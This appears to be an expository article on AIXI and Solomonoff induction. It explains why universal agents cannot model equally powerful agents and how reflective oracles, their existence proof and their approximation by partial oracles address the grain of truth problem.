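# Reflective oracles and the grain of truth problem: universal agents that can model each other and themselves

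## Why AIXI cannot model an agent as powerful as itself

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act as well as possible in an unknown world, given unlimited computing power. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced it in 2015.

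AIXI can learn to predict any world that a computer program could simulate, but no such world contains a second AIXI. Reflective oracles remove this limitation. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them to solve the grain of truth problem, a question from game theory about whether players who learn about one another can all start with beliefs that give some probability to what the others actually do.

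### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It has a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape, and no limit on running time. There is a Turing machine for every calculation a real computer can do. Some Turing machines finish and halt, but others run forever, and most of the problems with AIXI come from those that never halt.

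In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used Turing machines to give a general recipe for prediction. A source emits an endless string of zeros and ones, and a predictor must give a probability for the next bit. In Solomonoff induction the hypotheses are all the programs that might be producing the string. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 100-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes how each new bit eliminates every program that wrote a different bit or nothing. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the weight of the remaining programs that write a 1 next.

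The recipe works well in theory. Suppose that the string comes from some computable probability distribution. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of the squared forecast errors over all time is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that distribution, plus a constant; Hutter (2003) gives the bound in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Because this sum is finite over infinitely many forecasts, the errors shrink toward zero. The theorem requires the true source to be among the hypotheses, a condition that is central to this subject.

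AIXI extends the recipe from predicting to acting. Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share a pair of tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. A percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action after each history of actions and percepts.

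Since the agent does not know which environment it faces, it uses Solomonoff's weights, with the actions as an extra input. If the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$, the probability it assigns to the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{q\,:\;q(a_{1:t})\,=\,e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $q$ is an environment program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The sum is over exactly those programs that respond to these actions with these percepts. This weighted sum is AIXI's mixture. Its probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs never respond.

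AIXI then plans a certain number of cycles ahead, using the mixture to get the probability of each percept. It starts with the last cycle and finds the action with the highest expected reward for every history that could lead up to that cycle. Then it finds the best action for the cycle before, given that it will choose the best action in the last one, and so on back to the present.

Hutter saw strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". But Leike (2016) later showed, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, that an unlucky choice of weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI's trouble modelling other AIXIs is a separate problem that arises whatever the weights.

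### The agent outside its world

In the formula, the environment program $q$ receives the actions as input, like a user's keystrokes, and nothing inside $q$ computes them. The agent and the environment each have a work tape that the other cannot access, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. Because of this separation, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him.

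*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls the agents in these two cases Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and is made of the same pieces as the rest of it, so her own choice is one more fact about that world. Emmy is an embedded agent, and AIXI is an Alexei. The Alexei picture is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, as Leike points out, but it is false for a robot, because the processor that picks the robot's actions obeys the same physics as the objects around it.

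Other agents are a different case, because the environment program can include them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. If the rules of a game and the opponents' strategies are computable, a single Turing machine can simulate the game and the opponents together from one player's perspective. That machine is an ordinary hypothesis, and AIXI gives it positive weight. So AIXI has a hypothesis for a strong chess program, a weak one, or a table of colluding poker bots, but not for another AIXI.

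### Missing from its own hypothesis class

Solomonoff induction needs the next output of every hypothesis to make a forecast, and some hypotheses are programs that never produce one. The predictor can't wait forever for these programs, but if it gave up after a fixed time, it would also discard slow programs that were about to produce an output. It would have to determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

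His method was a form of diagonalization, which recurs often in this subject. One assumes that a perfect predictor of some kind exists, builds a program that does the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts for it, and derives a contradiction.

The method shows that no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs the predictor on the string so far and outputs whichever bit it gave the lower probability. The resulting string is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Solomonoff induction learns to predict every computable string, so it cannot be any of these predictors. AIXI's plans depend on the same kind of forecast, and it is uncomputable too, which Hutter names as the model's major drawback.

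Every hypothesis in AIXI's sum is a program. AIXI itself is not a program, so an environment containing a second AIXI is missing from the sum and has a weight of zero.

AIXI's class of environments is usually defined a little more widely, to include every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only ever rise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the mixture belongs to this wider class. One can run all programs side by side and add a program's weight to the total once it has produced the percepts in question. AIXI, which plans with the mixture, still does not belong. Its policy picks one definite action after each history, and the choice is settled as soon as the rising estimate for one action passes one half. Such a policy is therefore in the wider class only if it is computable,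 and AIXI's is not.

When AIXI meets another AIXI, the convergence theorem no longer applies, so its forecasts may never approach the truth. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian learner's beliefs may oscillate forever in this position, and its probabilities may be badly calibrated. AIXI's total predictive loss is still at most a constant worse than that of any computable predictor. But the known optimality results for its actions no longer apply, because they assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. This does not prove that AIXI would play badly against another AIXI, but it removes the reasons for expecting it to play well.

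Limiting an agent's computing power does not necessarily solve the problem, because a finite agent may still need more computing power than anything it can model. Hutter's AIXItl, a bounded version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. But AIXItl itself needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, which for $l = 20$ is about a million times the limit for any program it considers. Soares points out that any world that runs a bounded inductor of this kind takes more than $t$ steps per turn, so the inductor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

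Adding the missing policy by hand may not work either, because each addition can make another one necessary. Meulemans and colleagues consider two agents, A and B, who each have a list of policies the other might be using. Suppose B's actual policy is missing from A's list. Adding it changes A's forecasts, which may change A's best policy to one that is missing from B's list. Adding that policy to B's list may then change B's best policy, and the process is not guaranteed to end. The agents need a class of policies that already contains the best policies against itself, and finding a large class of this kind is the grain of truth problem.

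### Matching pennies between two programs

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, reduce the problem to a single move. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a dollar if the choices are the same. The other, the mismatcher, wins if they differ. Let both players be deterministic Turing machines with unlimited computing time, and let each have the other's source code. (A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that one can write such a pair of programs.)

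Suppose the matcher and the mismatcher each try to predict the other by running its code. The matcher simulates the mismatcher, which simulates the matcher, and so on forever, so neither program ever chooses.

No method of prediction can be right for both players, even one that avoids the loop. Both programs are deterministic, so the matcher must play either heads or tails. Suppose it plays heads. The mismatcher predicts this and plays tails. The matcher predicts that in turn and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction with the sides of the coin exchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who says that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

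Game theory has a standard solution. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the other players. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In matching pennies, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better to switch, but strategies can also be random. If the mismatcher plays heads with probability $p$, then the matcher wins with probability $p$ by playing heads and $1-p$ by playing tails. When $p$ is above one half, the matcher's best response is to always play heads, and the mismatcher's best response to that is to never play heads. So there is no equilibrium with $p$ above one half, and the same reasoning rules out $p$ below one half. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 0.5.

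Classical game theory partly sidesteps the problem, because it starts from an explicit list of the players and treats them as special objects, though in the real world a player is a physical thing like a rock or a cloud. Demski and Garrabrant add that an equilibrium removes the paradox by taking the agents' knowledge of their world as given, whereas an agent like AIXI has to learn what its world looks like. Letting the two programs flip coins isn't enough either, because if each still simulates the other to learn the odds, they enter the same infinite loop.

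### A halting oracle moves the problem up one level

No program can tell which programs halt, but one can assume a device that can. Such a device is an oracle, a black box that a Turing machine can consult during a computation, with no account of how the box works. A halting oracle takes a machine and an input and reports whether the machine halts on that input. With this oracle, a predictor can perform Solomonoff induction to any desired accuracy, because it can check whether a hypothesis will produce another bit before waiting for one.

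But the predictor is now a machine with a halting oracle, and a halting oracle answers questions only about machines without one. A stronger oracle could answer questions about machines that use the halting oracle, but not about machines that use the stronger oracle itself. This hierarchy of oracles has no highest level, and at every level the machines can predict all those below them but cannot in general predict one another. Giving both players of matching pennies a stronger oracle therefore does not help them predict each other.

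*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a simple attempt at an oracle that predicts the output of any machine, including machines that call the oracle. If the machine returns 0 or 1, the oracle must report that value. If the machine runs forever, the oracle may report either, so it doesn't have to decide which machines halt. This attempt fails on a machine that queries the oracle about its own output and then returns the opposite. The oracle always gives an answer, so this machine always halts, and the oracle's answer has to be correct. But the machine returns 1 if the answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1, so neither answer can be correct. This is matching pennies again, with the oracle as the matcher and the machine as the mismatcher, and a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction as the players do, by randomizing.

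### Self-reference and the boundary

Two objections to AIXI are easy to confuse, although each can arise without the other. The first concerns *self-reference*, because none of AIXI's hypotheses contains an agent as powerful as AIXI itself. The second concerns the *boundary* between agent and world, because the model places AIXI outside the world and lets it interact with the world only through actions and percepts. Demski and Garrabrant treat such difficulties as entangled, with some reason, since a world big enough to contain an agent may also contain copies of it.

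Soares's Heating Up game isolates the problem of the boundary between agent and environment. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or try to crack the box and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires a very large computation, and the box contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0. The game has no second agent and nothing uncomputable. The reward depends on the heat from the agent's computation, but an environment program receives only the agent's action and has no access to that heat.

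Suppose two programs play matching pennies, each sealed in a booth with one button for heads and another for tails. The boundary between agent and environment would be perfectly sharp, but the infinite regress of prediction would be just as bad. Leike's thesis treats the two problems separately. It gives a formal solution to the grain of truth problem but assumes throughout that the agent is distinct from its environment, because the theory of decisions for agents computed by their environment was still underdeveloped.

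## What a reflective oracle is and why one exists

A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1. Fallenstein and colleagues defined these oracles precisely and proved that they exist.

### The definition

These programs are *probabilistic oracle machines*, which are Turing machines that can also flip coins and ask the oracle questions. A coin's chance of heads can be any fraction, and the oracle always answers 0 or 1.

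A *query* is a pair $(M, p)$. Here $M$ is a machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1, and $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, the threshold. The question is whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Write $M^O$ for the machine $M$ running with the oracle $O$. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p) = 1) = 1$$

$$P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p) = 0) = 1$$

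If the probability is exactly $p$, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Take a machine that flips two fair coins and outputs 1 if both land heads. Its probability of outputting 1 is 0.25, so the oracle must answer 1 at a threshold of 0.2, must answer 0 at 0.3, and may give either answer at 0.25.

Calls to the oracle are independent, even when a machine repeats the same query, so specifying the probability of the answer 1 for each query describes the oracle completely.

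The oracle only compares a probability with a threshold because reporting exact probabilities would lead to a contradiction. A machine could look up its own probability of outputting 1, then output 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. This machine always gives the same output, so its probability of outputting 1 must be 0 or 1. But it outputs 1 if the probability is 0, and 0 if the probability is 1. With threshold questions, a machine can approximate a probability as closely as it likes, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the random answers at the threshold prevent it from determining the exact value.

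### Machines that do the opposite

The simple oracle of the previous section failed on a machine that queries the oracle about its own output and returns the opposite. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a version of this machine that uses a reflective oracle. The machine, called $L$ for "liar", contains its own source code, which Kleene's recursion theorem permits. It queries the oracle on $(L, 0.5)$ and outputs 1 if the answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1.

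Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x < 0.5$, then $1-x$ is above the threshold, so the oracle must always answer 1. But then $x = 1$, a contradiction. If $x > 0.5$, the oracle must always answer 0, so $x = 0$, which is also a contradiction. Therefore $x = 0.5$, and $L$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the only case in which the oracle may randomize.

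The definition lets an oracle answer with any odds at the threshold, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer the query about this machine with a fair coin flip.

The probability $x$ that the oracle answers 1 depends on the threshold. Suppose the liar queries the oracle on whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, and still outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $1-x$ were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer 1 and the machine would never output 1. If $1-x$ were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer 0 and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $1-x$ is exactly 0.3. The oracle therefore answers 1 with probability 0.7, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

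The oracle's probabilities need not be round numbers. Suppose a machine asks about itself twice, both times with a threshold of 0.5, and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $x$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $(1-x)^2$, because the calls are independent. By the same reasoning, this must equal 0.5, so $x = 1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.293. If the oracle repeated its earlier answer instead, the machine would behave like $L$, and $x$ would be 0.5 again.

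### Machines that may never halt

So far we have assumed that every machine halts with probability 1, but the hypotheses of Solomonoff induction include programs that run forever. Fallenstein and colleagues cover these with a small change to the second condition. The oracle must now answer 0 when the probability that $M$ does not output 0, which includes running forever, is below $p$. The condition stays the same for a machine that always halts with a 0 or a 1.

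Let $G$ be a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 0.5 and 0 at every threshold above 0.8. These conditions do not determine its answers at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8.

In sequence prediction, a machine receives the string so far as its input $x$ and outputs the next bit, so a query has three parts, $(M, x, p)$. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its bits. If the machine can get stuck, these products form a *semimeasure*. This is a function $\nu$ that gives every finite string a number between 0 and 1, with

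$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$$

For an ordinary probability measure, this inequality is an equality and the empty string has probability 1. If $G$ behaves the same way after every string, its probabilities add up to 0.7 over the one-bit strings, 0.49 over the two-bit strings, and about 0.03 over the ten-bit strings. The remaining probability at each length is the probability that $G$ stops before producing that many bits.

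A forecaster needs probabilities that add up to 1. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states the definition in a form that provides them. For each machine and input there is a single cutoff $q$, with

$$P(M^O(x)=1) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - P(M^O(x)=0)$$

The oracle always answers 1 at thresholds below $q$ and 0 at thresholds above $q$. It may randomize only at $q$ itself. In the *completion* of the machine, the next bit is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. For $G$, $q$ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. If $q$ is 0.6, then 0.1 of the missing 0.3 probability goes to the output 1 and 0.2 goes to the output 0.

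### Finding the completion by binary search

A machine can find the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range in which it might lie. Suppose again that the cutoff for $G$ is 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5 the oracle answers 1, so the cutoff is between 0.5 and 1. At 0.75 it answers 0, which leaves 0.5 to 0.75. At 0.625 it answers 0 again, and at 0.5625 it answers 1, which leaves 0.5625 to 0.625. Ten queries narrow the range to a width of less than a thousandth. If a threshold equals the cutoff exactly, the answer is random, but the search still converges to the cutoff, because the cutoff is an endpoint of whichever half the search keeps and all later answers narrow the range toward it.

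The search never runs $G$, so it cannot get stuck where $G$ does. Wyeth and colleagues explain that it uses only $G$'s description, and that the result is related to $G$'s behaviour only because the oracle is reflective.

In conference slides from July 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues turn this search into a machine that replaces $G$ and never gets stuck. It begins with a threshold of 0.5 and flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer and stops. On tails, it uses the oracle's answer to move to 0.25 or 0.75, flips again, and carries on with the search. The chance of stopping at the first answer is 1/2, at the second 1/4, at the third 1/8, and so on. For a cutoff of 0.6 the answers run 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.6. So the machine outputs 1 with probability

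$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{32} + \tfrac1{256} + \dots = 0.6$$

It needs two coin flips on average. The completed version of any machine is therefore the output of a machine that halts with probability 1, so completing this second machine changes nothing.

Every machine that consults the oracle finds the same cutoff for $G$, because the cutoff depends on the oracle's answers, not on which machine is asking. Two predictors that both include $G$ among their hypotheses will therefore use the same forecasts for $G$. Leike and colleagues consider this consistency especially important for a universal machine, which runs all the others and mixes their outputs. However, the oracle may complete two different programs differently even if they have the same output probabilities, with the same amount missing. A machine that needs the completed forecasts of $G$ therefore has to query the oracle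 about $G$ itself, not about another program that behaves like it.

The completed probabilities do not show whether a machine halts. No oracle could determine this for every machine that uses it, because a machine could query the oracle about whether the machine itself will run forever, then halt if the answer is yes and loop forever if the answer is no.

### Two versions of the definition

Wyeth and colleagues call an oracle with a single cutoff a *step* reflective oracle. The 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues used a looser definition that lets the oracle randomize at every threshold in the gap. For $G$, it could answer 1 with probability 0.9 at a threshold of 0.6 and with probability 0.2 at 0.61, or the other way round. A binary search can then end at a different point each time, so they define the completed probability as the average of the end points, which still gives a proper probability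 measure.

The two versions agree on every machine that halts with probability 1. The looser version slightly simplifies the proof that a program can approximate a reflective oracle, but it covers only machines with two possible outputs. Wyeth and colleagues return to the single cutoff, which they trace to the 2015 paper. That paper's stated conditions for non-halting machines are the looser ones, but its existence proof yields an oracle with a single cutoff.

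Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle that does not use completion to fill in the missing probability. It compares thresholds only with the forecasts of a weighted mixture of all the machines that use the oracle. However, before consulting the oracle about each new bit, a machine must set a limit on how many queries it will make for that bit. This limit rules out optimal planning over an unlimited future, which a reflective oracle allows.

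### The existence proof

The definition of a reflective oracle is circular, because the correct answers depend on what the machines do, which in turn depends on the oracle's answers. A definition like this could easily be impossible to satisfy, as the failed oracles have shown.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by treating it as a *fixed point* of a procedure for correcting errors, meaning that the procedure leaves it unchanged. They use Ky Fan's 1952 generalization of a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani. John Nash had used Kakutani's theorem to prove that games have equilibria.

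The proof works with two functions, which one can picture as infinite tables of numbers between 0 and 1:

- $\text{query}(M,p)$ is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query $(M,p)$.
- $\text{eval}(M)$ is the probability that the machine $M$ outputs 1.

A "machine" here includes the current contents of its tapes, so a machine halfway through a computation counts as a separate machine with its own entry in eval. Nothing yet requires the entries to make sense, so a table could give a probability of 0.9 to a machine that outputs 0.

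The correction procedure takes a pair of tables, query and eval, and produces new ones, query′ and eval′. It computes query′ from the old eval. If $\text{eval}(M)$ is above $p$, then $\text{query}'(M,p)$ is 1, and if it is below $p$, then $\text{query}'(M,p)$ is 0. If the two are equal, $\text{query}'(M,p)$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

To fill in $\text{eval}'(M)$, it looks only at the very next step of $M$:

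- If $M$ halts with output 1 or 0, the entry is that output. If it halts with something else, any entry will do.
- If $M$ takes an ordinary step and becomes the machine $N$, the entry is $\text{eval}(N)$.
- If $M$ flips a coin and becomes $N$ with probability $r$ and $N'$ otherwise, the entry is the average $r\,\text{eval}(N) + (1-r)\,\text{eval}(N')$.
- If $M$ consults the oracle, the procedure treats the call as a coin flip, with the old query table supplying the probability of the answer 1.

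Since some entries are free, a pair of tables can have many acceptable corrections. The procedure is therefore a *set-valued map*, which assigns to each pair the set of all its acceptable corrections. A fixed point is a pair that belongs to its own set of acceptable corrections.

Any fixed point gives a reflective oracle. To see why, follow a machine $M$ for $t$ steps. The rules make $\text{eval}(M)$ an average of the entries for all the states that $M$ could be in by then, weighted by their probabilities. States that have halted with output 1 contribute 1, those that have halted with output 0 contribute 0, and all others contribute something in between. So $\text{eval}(M)$ is at least the probability that $M$ has output 1 within $t$ steps, and at most the probability that it has not output 0. As $t$ grows, this becomes

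$$P(M^O=1) \;\le\; \text{eval}(M) \;\le\; P(M^O \ne 0)$$

If $M$ halts with probability 1 and outputs a bit, the two ends are equal and $\text{eval}(M)$ is the true probability of a 1. The rule for the query table is then the definition of a reflective oracle. If $M$ may run forever, $\text{eval}(M)$ is the cutoff $q$. The proof also shows why the cutoff can be arbitrary. If $M$ returns to the same state at every step, the rule reduces to $\text{eval}(M) = \text{eval}(M)$, which is true for any value.

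Correcting the tables repeatedly may never reach a fixed point, as the liar example shows. Suppose that in the initial tables the oracle answers 1 to the liar's query and the liar outputs 1. The first correction leaves the oracle's answer at 1 and changes the liar's output to 0. The second changes the answer to 0, the third changes the output back to 1, and the fourth changes the answer back to 1. This restores the initial tables, so the cycle repeats forever without reaching the fixed point, where both entries are 0.5. Kakutani's theorem does not need the corrections to converge, because it proves that a fixed point exists without finding it.

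### What the theorem needs, and what randomness contributes

The theorem imposes conditions on the space of all pairs of tables and on the map.

The space must be *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two of its points is also in the space. This holds because averaging two tables entry by entry gives another table of numbers between 0 and 1. The space must also be *compact*, which roughly means that any infinite sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. Tychonoff's theorem guarantees this for tables with entries in [0, 1], however many entries there are.

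For each pair of tables, the set of acceptable corrections must be convex too, and it must be nonempty and contain its limit points. These conditions are easy to check, because the rules either fix an entry's value or let it range over the whole interval.

Lastly, the map must have a *closed graph*. This means that if a sequence of pairs converges, and acceptable corrections of those pairs also converge, then the limit of the corrections must be an acceptable correction of the limit of the pairs. The eval entries meet this condition because the rules only add and multiply, which preserves limits. For the query entries, if $\text{eval}(M)$ is above $p$ in the limit, then it is above $p$ from some point in the sequence onwards, so the corrected answer is 1 from that point on and 1 in the limit. The case below $p$ is the same with 0 in place of 1. If $\text{eval}(M)$ equals $p$ in the limit,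 every answer is acceptable.

Wyeth and colleagues add a detail that the 2015 proof leaves out. Using sequences to check that a graph is closed is valid only in certain spaces, and this space qualifies because each point in it has only countably many entries.

These conditions explain why the oracle has to randomize exactly at the threshold. As $\text{eval}(M)$ approaches $p$ from above, the corrected answer stays at 1, so a closed graph requires that 1 be acceptable at $p$. Approaching from below shows that 0 must be acceptable as well, and convexity then requires the same of every probability in between. If an oracle could only answer 0 or 1 with certainty, its possible answers would not form a convex set and the theorem would not apply. Such an oracle could not handle the liar, whose fixed point is a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

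The proof shows only that a reflective oracle exists. Leike and colleagues later gave a constructive proof, which also shows how a program can approximate such an oracle.

### Many reflective oracles

The liar has only one consistent answer, but other machines can have several. One example is a machine that queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of 0.5 and outputs the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, and the only other possibility is a fair coin flip. The definition allows all three, so different reflective oracles can give different answers about this machine. A machine can therefore rely on its oracle's predictions about another machine only if both use the same oracle.

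One can also choose some of the answers in advance. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any oracle and any set of queries, there is a second oracle that satisfies the reflective conditions on that set and gives the same answers as the original to all other queries. The proof is almost the same as before, except that the correction procedure doesn't change the copied answers. These answers may be wrong, because the new oracle repeats any errors the original makes outside the set, such as answering that a machine which always outputs 1 never does so.

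Wyeth and colleagues describe when one can fix some of an oracle's answers in advance and still make it reflective on all queries. This works if the fixed answers are correct and cover a group of machines that query the oracle only about members of the group. One can then extend the answers to all other machines. The extension cannot change what the machines in the group do, because they never ask about machines outside it, so the fixed answers stay correct. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a set of linearly independent vectors to a basis.

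The simplest such group is a single machine that runs forever without consulting the oracle. Any completion of it is acceptable, so one can choose any probabilities for each input, including ones that no program could compute. Every probability measure is therefore computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle makes all measures computable, since there are only countably many machines.

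This freedom is enough to let a reflective oracle encode the answers to Turing's halting problem. One could set the cutoff for the looping machine on its $n$th input to 1 if the $n$th ordinary program halts, and to 0 if it does not. A machine with this oracle could then solve the halting problem with one query per program. Yet Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can solve the halting problem with *every* reflective oracle. The halting information in this example comes from the choice of cutoffs, not from the oracle being reflective.

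Wyeth and colleagues show that if an ordinary program can calculate the probability a measure gives to every string, to any desired accuracy, then one machine produces that measure whichever reflective oracle it uses. They leave open whether any other measures have this property.

### More than two outputs

An agent usually has more than two actions, and its percepts are rarely single bits, so Wyeth and colleagues extend the definition to machines that output a symbol from any finite alphabet. A query then also names a symbol, and the question is whether the machine outputs it with probability above $p$.

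Each symbol $\alpha$ has its own cutoff $q_\alpha$, which must be at least the probability that the machine outputs $\alpha$. With two symbols, one cutoff determines the other, since they add up to 1. With three or more, this is no longer automatic. For a machine that never halts and has three possible outputs, an oracle could set all three cutoffs to 0.5, for a total of 1.5. So the definition adds the requirement

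$$\sum_\alpha q_\alpha = 1$$

The only change to the existence proof is that each entry of eval is now a list of probabilities that add up to 1, instead of a single number. Averaging two such lists gives another such list, so the space is still convex and the rest of the proof holds.

Games require one more refinement, because some machines output actions and others output percepts. In matching pennies, a player's machine should output heads or tails, while the game's machine should output a result such as a win or a loss. If each kind of output had its own oracle, each oracle would have to answer queries about machines that use the others, because a player's machine needs to query an oracle about the game, and the game may contain other players.

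Wyeth and colleagues instead use one oracle and give every symbol a *type*. The cutoffs within each type must add up to 1, so the probabilities of heads and tails add up to 1, and so do those of a win and a loss. The symbol in the query determines the expected type of output. If a player's machine outputs a percept instead of an action, the oracle handles this like a failure to halt and redistributes the probability among the actions.

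## How closely a reflective oracle can be computed

An ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle, although nobody running the program can tell how close it has come. The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for finding its answers. Wyeth and colleagues remark that, judging by that proof, even the whole hierarchy of halting oracles might have been too weak to compute the completed probabilities.

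### Four levels of computability

Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

- A function is *computable* if a program can output its exact value and halt. The number of ones in a string is an example.
- A function is *estimable* if a program can approximate it to any accuracy requested in advance. No program can finish printing the digits of $\sqrt{2}$, but a program can print as many as one likes. Many authors call such functions computable too.
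- A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates that only ever rise and that converge to the true value. AIXI's hypotheses all have this property, and so does the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a string.
- A function is *limit-computable* if a program can produce estimates that converge to the true value but may go up and down on the way. Solomonoff's forecast for the next bit is an example. It is one rising quantity divided by another, so new hypotheses can push the estimate in either direction. Leike shows that this forecast is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable.

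We can stop a program for a limit-computable function at any time and read its current estimate. The estimate will be good if the program has run for long enough, but we don't know how long that is. If we had a halting oracle, we could write a second program that halts if the estimate ever moves more than a thousandth from its current value, and ask the oracle whether that program halts. If it doesn't, the current estimate is within a thousandth of the limit.

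### Partial oracles

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. According to Leike's thesis, Fallenstein sketched the proof and Leike worked it out.

The proof begins with a list of all possible queries, $q_1, q_2, q_3$ and so on. A *k-partial oracle* is a table that gives, for each of the first $k$ queries, a probability of answering 1 that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. With $k = 2$, each of the two probabilities has five possible values (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1), so there are 25 possible tables, and with $k = 3$ there are 729.

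A machine can run with such a table in place of a full oracle, under three restrictions. It stops after $k$ steps, and it stops if it makes a query that is not in the table. The third restriction withholds a small margin from every answer. If the table's value for a query is $v$, the machine receives

- the answer 1 with probability $v - 2^{-(k+1)}$,
- the answer 0 with probability $1 - v - 2^{-(k+1)}$,

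and otherwise stops without any output. (A negative probability counts as zero.)

The margin allows for rounding. Rounding a true reflective oracle's answers to the nearest multiple of $2^{-k}$ changes each value by at most $2^{-(k+1)}$. Withholding this much ensures that a machine using the rounded table is never more likely to output a given bit than with the true oracle. The other two restrictions can only reduce the chance of an output further.

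A table is *partially reflective* if each of its queries $(M, x, p)$ meets two conditions. If $M$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$ in the restricted run, the table's value must be 1. If $M$ outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$ in that run, the value must be 0. Checking this takes finite time, since there are $k$ queries and each machine runs for at most $k$ steps. Any table made by rounding a true reflective oracle passes. A bad table may also pass until $k$ is large enough to reveal the error.

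### The liar at k = 2

The machine $L$ from the previous section queries the oracle on whether $L$ itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose this query is one of the first two on the list, and ignore the limit on steps. The margin is 1/8.

| Value in the table | Probability that L outputs 1 | Probability that L outputs 0 | Result of the check |
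|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/8 | 0 | fails, the value would have to be 1 |
| 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 | fails, the value would have to be 1 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | passes |
| 3/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | fails, the value would have to be 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 7/8 | fails, the value would have to be 0 |

Only 1/2 passes. Both outputs then have probability 3/8, which is below the threshold, so the check demands nothing.

Here the correct value happens to be on the grid, but for the liar with a threshold of 0.3 it is 0.7, and the nearest multiple of 1/4 is 3/4. Without a margin, the value 3/4 would make this machine output 0 with probability 0.75. That is above $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, so the check would reject the table, and it would also reject the other four values. With the margin, the probability of a 0 is only 0.625, so the table passes.

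### The search

A table for $k+1$ queries *extends* a table for $k$ queries if each old value changes by at most $2^{-(k+1)}$, one step on the finer grid. The new query can take any value on that grid.

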